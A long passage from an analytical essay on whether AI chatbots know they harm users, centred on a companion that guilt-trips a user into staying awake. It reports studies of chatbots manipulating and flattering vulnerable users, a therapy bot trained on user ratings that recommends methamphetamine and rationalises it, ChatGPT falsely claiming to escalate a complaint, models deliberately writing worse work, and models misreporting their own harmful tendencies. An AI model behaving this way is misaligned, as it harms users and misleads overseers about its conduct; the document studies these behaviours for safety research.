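Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user in Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They used language models to generate about 14,000 conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, level of education or social class. After each conversation they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained probes to predict the attribute from the model's internal activity at the end of that sentence. On new conversations of the same kind, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. They then built a dashboard that showed people the probes' readings beside their chat and let them correct the model's representation of them.

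In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this accuracy the wording alone could explain. A simple classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters, not the model's activity, was right 92% to 98% of the time. This is not surprising, because the conversations were written under instructions to make the user's age or gender show. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model represents these traits.

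Chen and Wu's team also steered the model, and Garg's analysis does not affect that result. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, then steered the model towards one kind of user and towards the opposite kind. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users in 93% to 100% of cases. For instance, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but said there were no direct flights after being steered towards a poorer user. So activity along these directions can change what the model tells people. But strong steering may bring out associations that the model would not otherwise use. Removing the signal during an ordinary conversation would better test whether the model uses them without steering.

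*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses conversations with human participants instead of invented users. Probes on Gemma and Llama models generally identified participants' demographic groups better than random guessing, and better than always naming the largest group, in some of the later layers. This test is easier to pass than Garg's because the topic of a conversation may reveal the participant's group.

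In the goodnight example, the user's feelings matter more than her age or class. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues) traced the inference of emotions from text to specific regions of several models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then used the model's activity on the stories to find a direction for each emotion, such as "terrified" or "guilty".

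They then compared messages that were almost identical. In one pair, a user says they feel great and free of pain after taking Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. When the dose changed from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, activity along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers. The user had expressed no fear, so the activity reflected the situation rather than the user's stated mood. Garg's objection is weaker here, because the changed digit indicates danger only to a reader with some information about doses.

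These directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text. Claude has one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the emotion of the other speaker. It uses both sets for users, for itself and for characters in dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting record of a speaker's mood, but their probe did not seem to capture one in ordinary documents. The model can still retrieve information from earlier messages when it becomes relevant. A companion chatbot might therefore represent the user's exhaustion early in a chat but no longer represent it when she says goodnight, unless something in its processing retrieves it.

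### How companions treat vulnerable users

Two audits from 2026 examined how deployed systems respond to people in difficulty. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation, some from chats donated by Replika and Character.AI users and the rest from a study in which 110 people talked weekly to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. A language model assigned each user message one of five states, such as distress about an event, distress about oneself, or no vulnerability, and sorted each reply into one of seven kinds. The researchers then estimated how likely each system was to give each kind of reply to a user in each state.

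When users were distressed about themselves, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer advice or practical support. Replika was 22 points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. These gaps do not reflect the systems alone, because the groups of users and the settings also differed. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. With users distressed about themselves, it increasingly set limits or referred them elsewhere instead of disagreeing.

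GPT-4.1 also asked fewer questions of people who scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness, although Chu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. Those scores came from questionnaires, which the chatbot presumably never saw. If the difference is real, something in what these people wrote changed its replies. It could have been information about their state of mind, or only a cue such as shorter messages. The chatbot that targeted 2% of simulated users could also have relied on an arbitrary cue.

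In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the AI companion Replika with nine simulated users. These represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and members of the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent their lack of sexual partners. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable description of each user. The simulated users got to know Replika over 40 exchanges and then raised risky subjects in 25 scenarios of up to 15 turns.

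Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The share reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders talked about ways of compensating for food they had eaten, and 56.2% when users with post-traumatic stress talked about drugs or alcohol. An emotion classifier labelled 39.8% of Replika's replies as curious, 20.7% as caring, and almost none as disapproving.

A companion can thus be attentive and harmful in the same reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening the "loving" direction in Claude made it more sycophantic. In one example, a user was afraid to paint disasters because the paintings seemed to come true. Claude normally suggested coincidence and ways to test the belief, but with the direction strengthened, it called the painting a "profound gift". This suggests that a system might register that a user is upset and reply warmly, yet harm them because the warmth leaves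 no room for disagreement.

Replika's replies don't show whether it had registered the danger. All nine simulated users came from high-risk groups, so the study had no comparison case, such as a healthy person asking about skipping dinner. Without one, Juneja and Lomidze can't tell whether Replika treated vulnerable users differently or would have encouraged anyone in the same way.

### Representing something as harmful

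A model that refuses to help with a crime may represent the crime as harmful, or it may only have learned to refuse requests that look a certain way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models have distinct internal directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgment of the instruction.

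Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise found that removing a tiny share of a model's weights greatly reduced its harmful replies but left it able to recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

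If training for engagement works in a similar way, it could make the guilt reply more common without erasing the model's information that guilt trips are harmful. But these experiments concern requests, such as one for malware. A probe for harmful instructions would presumably classify "Goodnight, I'm off to bed" as harmless, since the message itself is harmless and the harm would come from the chatbot's answer. A model that judges requests well might not judge its own answers in the same way.

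In a test conversation reported by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user asked Claude for game features that would maximise engagement among young, lower-income players who spent heavily on chance-based rewards. Activity along the "anger" direction rose as Claude listed the harms in its written reasoning, and Claude refused. The model evidently had information that pursuing engagement can exploit vulnerable people. It used this information when a user proposed the scheme in plain terms, but nobody tells the companion that its guilt-inducing reply is a scheme.

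In part of *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) examine whether models represent a user's suffering, as opposed to the harmfulness of a request. They found a direction for pain in 25 open models by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, misfortune, bodily sensations and neutral events. They then ran the models on 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, threatened or mistreated the model, and in others the user was grieving, injured, abused or in crisis. The table gives the average activity along the pain direction just before the model's reply, in standard deviations from each model's mean over all the conversations.

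| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | Suffering of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

A user's suffering scored even lower on pain than neutral conversations did (−0.35). The researchers built the pain direction by subtracting what pain shares with fear and other negative emotions, so a low score does not mean the models detect nothing wrong. Activity along the directions for those other emotions was higher for the user's suffering than for harm to the model, which Tagliabue and colleagues take as a sign that the models recognise the user's situation as distressing.

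They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the model's own pain from the pain of whoever speaks next, because they read the activity where the model is about to speak. This caveat matters because Claude has two sets of emotion directions. If pain in these models works like emotions in Claude, the models could represent the user's pain along a different direction, which the researchers did not measure.

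A model can know that it is harming a user whether or not it represents the suffering as its own. The larger gap in the evidence is that in all these conversations the user was already suffering from some other cause before the model replied. A model could recognise that a user is grieving without having any information about whether its next sentence will make her feel worse.

### Linking an action to its consequences

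The simplest way to test whether consequences affect a model's behaviour is to tell the model about them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. The prompts presented each task as a competition, and some added that a sponsor would fund a particular cause if the model's entry won. Other models then compared pairs of entries without seeing the stated consequences.

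When the cause was harmful, the model's entry beat one written with no cause at stake only 40.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 35.7% to 45.3%). Equal quality would give 50%. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, where the win rate was 29.9%. The researchers had removed outright refusals, so the models were complying with the request but doing worse work, though nobody had told them to. This is evidence that the models use information about harmful outcomes when they act, since it changed what they wrote.

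This is weaker evidence that the models weigh outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also inferred each model's preferences from its choices between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The choices were consistent, but entries written for a preferred outcome beat entries written for a less preferred one only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. A writer who cared about consequences would presumably try harder for a cause she favoured as well as less hard for one she opposed. Training had probably taught the models to avoid the harmful causes, so mentioning them may have triggered something like a partial refusal.

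Describing an action's harm can also make a model more likely to choose it, at least under heavy manipulation. Tagliabue and colleagues steered three specially trained Qwen models along the pain direction and let them press buttons with described effects, such as deleting the user's photos. Unsteered, the models almost never chose the harmful buttons. When the researchers told the steered 32-billion-parameter model to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. If steering had only made the model ignore the harm, it would presumably have chosen each about equally often.

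The prompts described the consequences, so none of this tests foresight. In the goodnight example, the chatbot has to work out that the guilt-inducing reply will make the user lose sleep. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) sets out the comparison needed to test this. A model acting through software tools receives the facts and is either told what harm would follow or left to infer it. A model that avoids the action only when told about the harm can use that information, but has not shown that it can infer the harm itself.

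### Effects that the model never observes

Some effects of a reply appear within the conversation. If the user answers "ok, ten more minutes, sorry", the companion receives evidence that the guilt worked, and perhaps that the user feels bad. A model could learn to predict such answers. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes probes that track persuasion, the listener's personality and the persuader's strategy from turn to turn. But the researchers trained the probes on a different model from the one that wrote the conversations. The results therefore show that a model can detect persuasion in a conversation it reads. They don't show whether the persuading model registered its effect on the listener.

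Other effects appear much later and outside the conversation. After months of staying up to console her companion, the user may be tired at work, see less of her friends and find it harder to spend an evening alone. The companion does not observe most of this, because it receives only her messages and whatever notes the app keeps.

A model could still predict such harm, just as a doctor can predict what smoking will do to a patient she will never see again. The training text describes many people who became dependent on someone and regretted it. But the model would have to apply this general knowledge to a particular user and reply, and no later observation corrects a mistake.

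None of these studies shows a model representing a delayed harm that its own reply would cause the user. The longest, by Chu and colleagues, covers four weeks and measures how the chatbot's replies changed. It does not measure what happened to the users or what the chatbot predicted would happen to them.

### An experiment for the goodnight example

Researchers could look for knowledge of the case by keeping the conversation almost word for word the same and varying whether the guilt reply would do harm, as Claude's response to the two doses of Tylenol suggests. Suppose it is midnight, the user says goodnight, and the companion's notes include the line "She has to be up at 5." In a second version the line is "She has to be up at 11." Only the number differs, but an extra hour of chatting would harm her much more in the first version.

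A probe might react to the number itself, so the experiment needs two more versions in which the user's brother, in another city, has to be up at 5 or at 11. A probe might also detect only that the user is short of sleep. To rule this out, researchers would have the model read both the guilt reply and the plain goodbye in every version. A signal about her tiredness should be about the same after either reply, while a signal about the harm the reply will do should be stronger after the guilt reply.

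Let G be the probe's score for harm after the guilt reply minus its score after the plain goodbye. The signal specific to this case is then:

case signal = (G_her,5 − G_her,11) − (G_brother,5 − G_brother,11)

If the four values of G were 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the case signal would be (0.7 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.4. If the model's activity marked all guilt-inducing messages as equally hurtful, G would be the same in all four versions and the case signal would be zero, even though the model had general knowledge of the harm.

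The researchers should train the probe on unrelated examples in which the same message hurts one person but not another, such as an offer of wine to a guest who has stopped drinking and to one who hasn't. They should also check how well a classifier given only the text performs, as Garg recommends, and separately vary how often the user's notes record that she stays when pressed. Otherwise the early alarm could work like the red armband, as a cue for whether the guilt reply will earn a reward.

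So far the experiment would show only that the model represents harm in a reply it reads. The next step is to have the model write its own reply, and to measure its activity just before the first word and again as it writes. If the signal appears only after the model has written "I've waited for you all day", it can't have affected those words, but it could still affect the rest of the reply.

Finally, the researchers would strengthen the harm signal, or weaken it by patching in activity from the version with the late alarm, and count how often the model sends the guilt reply. They would compare the results with those of a random change of the same size, since any large disturbance can alter a model's behaviour.

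| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No case signal | No evidence of knowledge of the case |
| A signal, but changing it has no effect on the reply | The model has the information but does not use it here |
| Strengthening the signal makes guilt replies rarer | The information counts against the guilt reply, and where the model sends it anyway, something outweighs it |
| Strengthening the signal makes guilt replies more common | The information helps to guide the model towards the guilt reply |

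The first two results would be less conclusive than the others because the probe may have missed the signal or other parts of the model may carry the same information.

The same design could test whether the model predicts delayed harm. The user could have cancelled one evening with friends this month to stay home and chat in one version of the notes, and nine in the other. A reply that keeps her talking tonight would lose her the same amount of sleep in both versions, so any difference in the signal would have to come from a longer-term prediction. To count as knowledge, that prediction would also have to be true, and the model's activity can't show whether it is. Researchers would have to follow real users for months to find out whether those who received such replies ended up worse off.

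## Does a model know that it has the tendency?

People can know that interrupting is rude without noticing that they interrupt. Likewise, a chatbot may have the information that guilt-inducing replies hurt people but not that it sends them. Testing for this self-knowledge requires asking the chatbot whether it sends such replies, not only whether they are harmful.

Even a true answer may not show self-knowledge, because the model may only be repeating what people have written about chatbots. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model an unusual tendency that it could not have read about. They can also check whether the model's answers fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour.

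### Describing a tendency that nobody mentioned

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models unusual tendencies by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. Some models learned to prefer risky bets to safe ones, and others learned to write computer code with security holes. A third group played a game in which they had to get a person to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves or revealing the aim. The examples showed the behaviour without describing it, yet the models could describe it afterwards. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes an example of what a model trained on the flawed code could say, "The code I write is insecure".

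Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these three experiments to find out how small a change to the model is enough. They left the model's own weights W alone and trained a small correction to them, so that a layer with input x gives the output:

h = (W + (α/r) × BA) x

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and its rank, r, limits how complicated it can be. At the lowest rank, r = 1, B is a single vector and Ax is a single number, so for any input, the correction can only add a multiple of B to the layer's output.

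With a correction of this kind in only one layer, the models gave answers that matched their new tendency 100% of the time for risky bets, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two versions of the word game. A much larger correction, spread over every layer, did better only on the word game. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the correction with a fixed vector added to the model's activity.

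The vector may simply carry something like "risk". Adding it would then make the model choose risky bets and also make it more likely to answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" That answer would be true, and it would change if the tendency changed, but the model would need no information about itself to give it. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and neither produced many correct self-descriptions when the researchers used it in place of the other. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for separate contexts, without any unified awareness of themselves.

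A tendency to harm people can also show up in a model's answers about itself. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to 800 trivia questions. This narrow training made the models broadly harmful, as other researchers had already observed. For instance, the models gave dangerous advice and incited violence. They also rated themselves as more harmful than before. Across 15 versions of the models, including some trained on insecure code, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

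The researchers then trained the trivia models on the correct answers to undo the damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average self-rating for harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model had mostly recovered, while the two smaller ones described themselves as much safer than before, though their behaviour had improved little. A company that repairs a companion app and then asks it whether it still pressures users could be falsely reassured in the same way.

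### Noticing an internal state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must not infer the description from its own earlier words. It must also register the state as its own before or while describing it. Lindsey illustrates this last condition with a model whose activity researchers push towards the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then simply produce "love" because the push has made it the most likely next word. A model that answers "risk" because its activity leans towards "risk" would fail this condition in the same way.

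To avoid this problem, Lindsey asked models whether they noticed an unusual thought. In one trial, Lindsey added a direction for text in capital letters to Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity. The model reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection had a suitable strength and location. Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

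Some models can sometimes detect what is going on in their own processing, but that does not mean they know their own habits. A person can notice that she is angry now without knowing that she loses her temper every Monday. Similarly, a companion chatbot that could detect an urge to keep the user talking would not know from that alone how often it acts on such urges.

### Asking about "you" and asking about AI in general

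Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know their ordinary habits. They ran nine evaluations of sycophancy, bias, lying under pressure and other behaviour on six smaller models and three leading ones. They tested each leading model with and without written reasoning, which made twelve model entries in total. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back, then asked the model to predict these rates.

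Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions mainly by correlation, which measures whether a model predicts higher rates where it behaves worse, and separately recorded whether its predictions were too low. Suppose a companion sends the guilt reply to 10% of farewells in the afternoon, 30% in the evening and 50% after midnight. If it predicts 0%, 10% and 20%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the predictions are 20 percentage points too low on average. If it predicts 0% at every hour, it shows no knowledge of the pattern, and Blandfort and Pawar would score it zero.

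The table shows the average correlations with the behaviour of the model in question.

| Who or what supplied the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
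| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped the models, but asking them about themselves did not. Averaging several models' answers tends to remove errors, which may account for some of the 0.35. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers correlated almost as closely with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The models seem to have a fair idea of how AI assistants behave, and to describe themselves accordingly.

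This would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 56%. The actual estimates ranged from about 4% for a test of general ability to about 97% for tests of whether AI agents follow a policy, with sycophancy in between. On most of the tests, the models had something individual to know about themselves.

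There was one possible sign of self-knowledge: when models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves added a little information, including on sycophancy, even after the researchers accounted for how other models behaved. But this could come from reading the items well. Some models also rated themselves strongest on the subjects where they were most sycophantic.

The word "you" did clearly affect the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate for AI agents in general. In a follow-up test of the wording, 72% of the individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about a generic agent. Models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked about themselves, and to estimate a frequency when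 asked about AI agents.

Models denied the behaviour more strongly when researchers spelled out what was wrong with it. In one evaluation, models could earn points by choosing a wrong answer. Given a vague description, one Gemini model predicted that it would do this 75% of the time on average. Its prediction fell to zero when the researchers explained exactly what they were measuring. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its own rate from one that has the information but gives a lower figure.

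### One implanted tendency and many ordinary ones

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Betley and colleagues, because the two teams asked their models different questions. Betley's team gave each model one strong tendency, which it could describe in a word or two. Blandfort and Pawar asked about many ordinary tendencies and how each varied between situations. A gambler may know that she likes risk and still be unable to rank dozens of games by how much she would bet on each.

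A correlation across situations would also miss a model that knew only its overall level. A model that knew it was more sycophantic than most, but not on which subjects, would score zero. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported similar average levels for themselves, so there was little sign of this kind of self-knowledge either.

An implanted tendency may be easier to report because it is always active. The vector that Bozoukov and colleagues added was active both when the model chose between bets and when it answered questions about itself. An ordinary tendency to make users feel guilty for leaving might be active only when a lonely user says goodnight. If a developer asks the model at another time whether it pressures users to stay, its activity at that moment may contain no information about the tendency.

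Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation. The model's processing for a single reply can contain information about that reply, but a rate across thousands of conversations exists only as a pattern in the weights. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, using a method from Felix Binder and colleagues. Its accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its general habits hardly improved. They also trained models directly on records of their own behaviour. This helped the models describe the behaviour in the records but also changed that behaviour, so a model could end up partly describing how it used to behave.

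If this explanation is right, a chatbot's self-knowledge should depend on how broadly it was trained to show the tendency. A companion that flatters everyone might describe itself as a flatterer. One that sends guilt-inducing replies only to users whose notes mention a red armband would be much less likely to say so when asked by a user whose notes don't mention one. Researchers could test this by training both chatbots and asking each the same questions.

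### The reasons a model writes down

Many chatbots can write out their reasoning before they reply. This may seem a better source than an interview, because the model writes it while working on the reply. Williams and colleagues tried this with the therapy chatbot that had learned to encourage harmful habits in the users who rewarded it, giving it a scratchpad that the user could not see. The training had not included a scratchpad, so user ratings had never rewarded the reasoning itself. When they asked more mildly for its reasons, the chatbot mostly gave vague assurances that it was helping, so they told it to keep asking itself why until it reached the root of its motivation.

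The chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. When the dependent version of the restaurant owner asked about taking methamphetamine to get through the week, it reasoned that he needed his job and needed the drug to keep it. For the version who was willing to examine his addiction, it reasoned about the dangers of a relapse. When Williams and colleagues asked the chatbot to explain harmful advice it had already given, it reliably described the advice as harmless.

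A few passages are more sinister. In the restaurant owner's case, the chatbot wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". In a rare example, it said its motive was to keep control and power over the user's life. The line about therapy may not be an admission of engagement-seeking behaviour. Each training conversation in this setting consisted of a single reply, rewarded according to the user's rating, so nothing rewarded the chatbot for bringing anyone back. It may have acquired that goal anyway, but the line could equally come from what people have written about manipulative therapists, especially as the chatbot was instructed to give deeper and deeper motives.

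### Sincere belief or rationalisation?

There are two possible explanations for the chatbot's appeals to the user's welfare. The chatbot may recommend the drug because it sincerely but falsely believes that the drug will help him, in which case it does not know that it is hurting him. Or training may have already settled the recommendation, and the chatbot then writes whatever makes the recommendation look reasonable. Such a rationalisation provides little evidence about what the chatbot knows. The information that the drug will hurt the user might be present and have no effect, or it might never have become active.

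Williams and colleagues ran a test that helps separate these readings. They wrote a user's notes to rule out a charitable interpretation. In the notes, he had always opposed the drug, and thousands of doctors were certain that it would kill him. In most of its replies, the chatbot said the doctors were wrong. In one, it misread the notes and argued that the doctors were certain he would die *without* the drug. It advised against the drug in only one reply in twenty.

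A sincere belief should weaken when the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. Here the recommendation usually stayed the same while the reasons changed to fit it, as happens in rationalisation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because this was a small model that may just be poor at reading. In the one reply that advised against the drug, the chatbot had first reasoned its way to that advice, so the written reasoning may sometimes affect the recommendation.

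Researchers could test this by replacing the chatbot's reasoning. If they gave it a scratchpad that already concludes "this would kill him, so I should advise against it" and it still recommended the drug, then the reasoning would not determine its advice. They would also have to measure its internal activity to find out whether it registers the harm as it writes "he needs this".

People rationalise too. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described how shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none mentioned position. They sincerely gave a reason that sounded plausible because they did not know what had influenced them. In a 1990 review of motivated reasoning, Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still look for a justification that would persuade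 a neutral observer.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who deceive themselves know the truth. Suppose a father wrongly insists that his son is not stealing from him. On the traditional view, the father knows at some level that his son is a thief and hides this from himself. On Alfred Mele's view, the father's wish to think well of his son affects which evidence he notices and how he weighs it, so he may never come to believe, or know, the truth. The same two possibilities arose for sycophantic agreement.

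The comparison is limited because the father's false belief spares him a painful truth, and nobody has shown that the therapy chatbot is spared anything by believing that the drug is good for the user. Training only had to make the recommendation more likely, and a language model can produce a plausible argument for almost anything.

The problem extends beyond user ratings and drugs. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found similar motivated reasoning after ordinary reinforcement learning, when models were told to follow principles that conflicted with what training had rewarded. This happened even on harmless choices, such as between a small reward now and a larger one later. Developers cannot fix the problem simply by penalising bad reasons. In a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), penalising a model's written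 reasoning changed what it wrote about its shortcuts more than whether it took them.

### What a confession is worth

Some users confront chatbots about their behaviour. Allan Brooks talked for nearly a month with ChatGPT, which persuaded him that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks realised he had been misled and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. A reader of the transcript would see a chatbot taking responsibility, but both claims were false.

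How much a confession proves depends on how often a chatbot *without* the tendency would make the same one. In terms of odds:

odds after the confession = odds before × P(confession if it has the tendency) / P(confession if it does not)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI companion tends to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and it admits this when an angry user accuses it. If 80% of companions with the tendency would admit it under such pressure, but so would 60% of those without it, the admission raises the probability only to 57% (odds of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33). Now suppose that when someone asks neutrally, 20% of companions with the tendency admit it, but only 5% of those without it do. An admission then raises the probability from 50% to 80%, while a denial lowers it only to 46%.

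These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to think that accusations produce false confessions. A sycophantic model tends to agree with users' claims, including accusations. An accusation can also supply the content of the confession. Williams and colleagues confronted their chatbot after it had told a woman with a shopping problem to buy a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent. Speaking as an outside observer, they said it had given the opposite advice to people with slightly different character traits. The chatbot admitted that it had tailored its advice to her traits, then defended this as good therapy. The admission was correct, but the observer had just mentioned the traits and the chatbot's notes listed them, so it could have based the confession on that information.

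Lindsey's experiments show that a model can even claim to have intended an output that it did not choose. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added activity representing bread to the model's processing from before that point, the model said the word was intentional. This is evidence that its answer depended on its earlier activity and wasn't just a guess from the transcript, which is a reason to give its testimony some weight. It also means that a model's confession of intent can be wrong even if it is sincere, in whatever sense applies to a model.

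A model's denial of harmful behaviour is weaker evidence than an admission made under neutral questioning. Models estimate lower rates of harmful behaviour when the question is about "you", and many deny such behaviour in every situation, whatever they do in practice. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that "I would not" should not reassure anyone. They recommend that a developer who has to ask show the model the exact situations and ask what AI agents in general would do, since this predicts the model's behaviour about as well as asking about "you", with less of the flattering bias.

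A change in a model's answers can be more informative than any single answer. If a companion described itself as manipulative after an update, but the previous version did not when asked in the same words, the company would have good reason to investigate. If a companion stopped describing itself as manipulative after a repair, that would be weaker evidence that the repair had worked, because the self-ratings of the smaller GPT-4.1 models improved substantially while their behaviour lagged behind.

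A company can test for the tendency without relying on the model's own reports, by sending its companion chatbot a thousand farewells and counting the replies that try to make the user feel guilty. It is harder to establish whether the model knows it has the tendency, because even an accurate report may draw on information that became active only when someone asked.

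## Does knowing about the harm amount to intending it?

Someone who has a bad tooth pulled knows it will hurt, but she doesn't go to the dentist in order to feel pain. Similarly, a companion chatbot might have the information that its guilt-inducing reply will make the user lose an hour's sleep, but send it for a reason other than keeping her awake. Whether it intends the harm depends on the part the harm plays in its choice of reply.

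### Ends, means and side effects

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses a standard legal example to distinguish ends, means and foreseen side effects. A man plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The payout is his end, the thing he acts for. The destruction of the aircraft is his means, because he won't be paid without it. The passengers' deaths are a foreseen side effect, because he is sure they will die but would collect the same money if they survived.

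Direct intent is acting in order to bring about an outcome, as an end or as a means. Oblique intent is bringing about an outcome that one foresees as almost certain but does not aim at. If a man sets off an explosion to collect a payout, foreseeing that it will almost certainly kill people, he directly intends the payout and the explosion but obliquely intends the deaths. Knowing about a harm can therefore amount to intending it obliquely, but knowledge alone never amounts to direct intent. Courts can treat oblique intent as seriously as direct intent, even in murder cases.

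Ashton draws on the law to list twelve requirements for a definition of intent that suits algorithms. These matter most for the goodnight example:

| Requirement | In the goodnight example |
|---|---|
| The agent has a choice | The system could have sent the plain goodbye |
| The agent foresees the result, by its own model of the world | The system predicts that the guilt reply could keep the user in the chat |
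| A directly intended result need not be likely | A 40% chance of keeping her is enough |
| Intent does not depend on success | The system intended to keep her even if she logs off |
| Whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means | If the reply can keep her only by upsetting her, the system intends to upset her |
| An agent can obliquely intend side effects | The system may obliquely intend her lost sleep |

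On Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it directly intends something else and regards the side effect as almost certain, given either the action or the action's success. The second option covers a bomber whose bomb may not go off, and it also covers the guilt reply. Suppose the system sends the reply to keep the user in the chat, predicts a 40% chance that this will work, and predicts a 95% chance that she will lose sleep if she stays. The reply has only a 38% chance of making her lose sleep, but lost sleep is almost certain if the reply succeeds, so the system obliquely intends that harm. By contrast, one guilt reply is unlikely to make anyone dependent on the chatbot even if it works, so the system would at most be taking a risk of dependence that it foresees.

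Ashton's definition of direct intent is less successful. It requires the agent to aim at the result, but it counts the agent as doing so if another available action was less likely to cause that result. Read literally, this makes almost every avoidable side effect directly intended. The bomber could have stayed at home, so he would directly intend the passengers' deaths, which Ashton's own analysis classes as obliquely intended. Ashton replies that courts infer people's aims from their choices because they cannot observe those aims directly. This justifies treating a choice as evidence of an aim, but not defining the aim by the choice.

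### If the outcome were certain anyway

A better test for separating aims from side effects is whether the agent would still prefer its action if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. Suppose watering them also gets her shoes wet. She would still do it if her shoes were certain to get wet anyway, so wet shoes are only a side effect.

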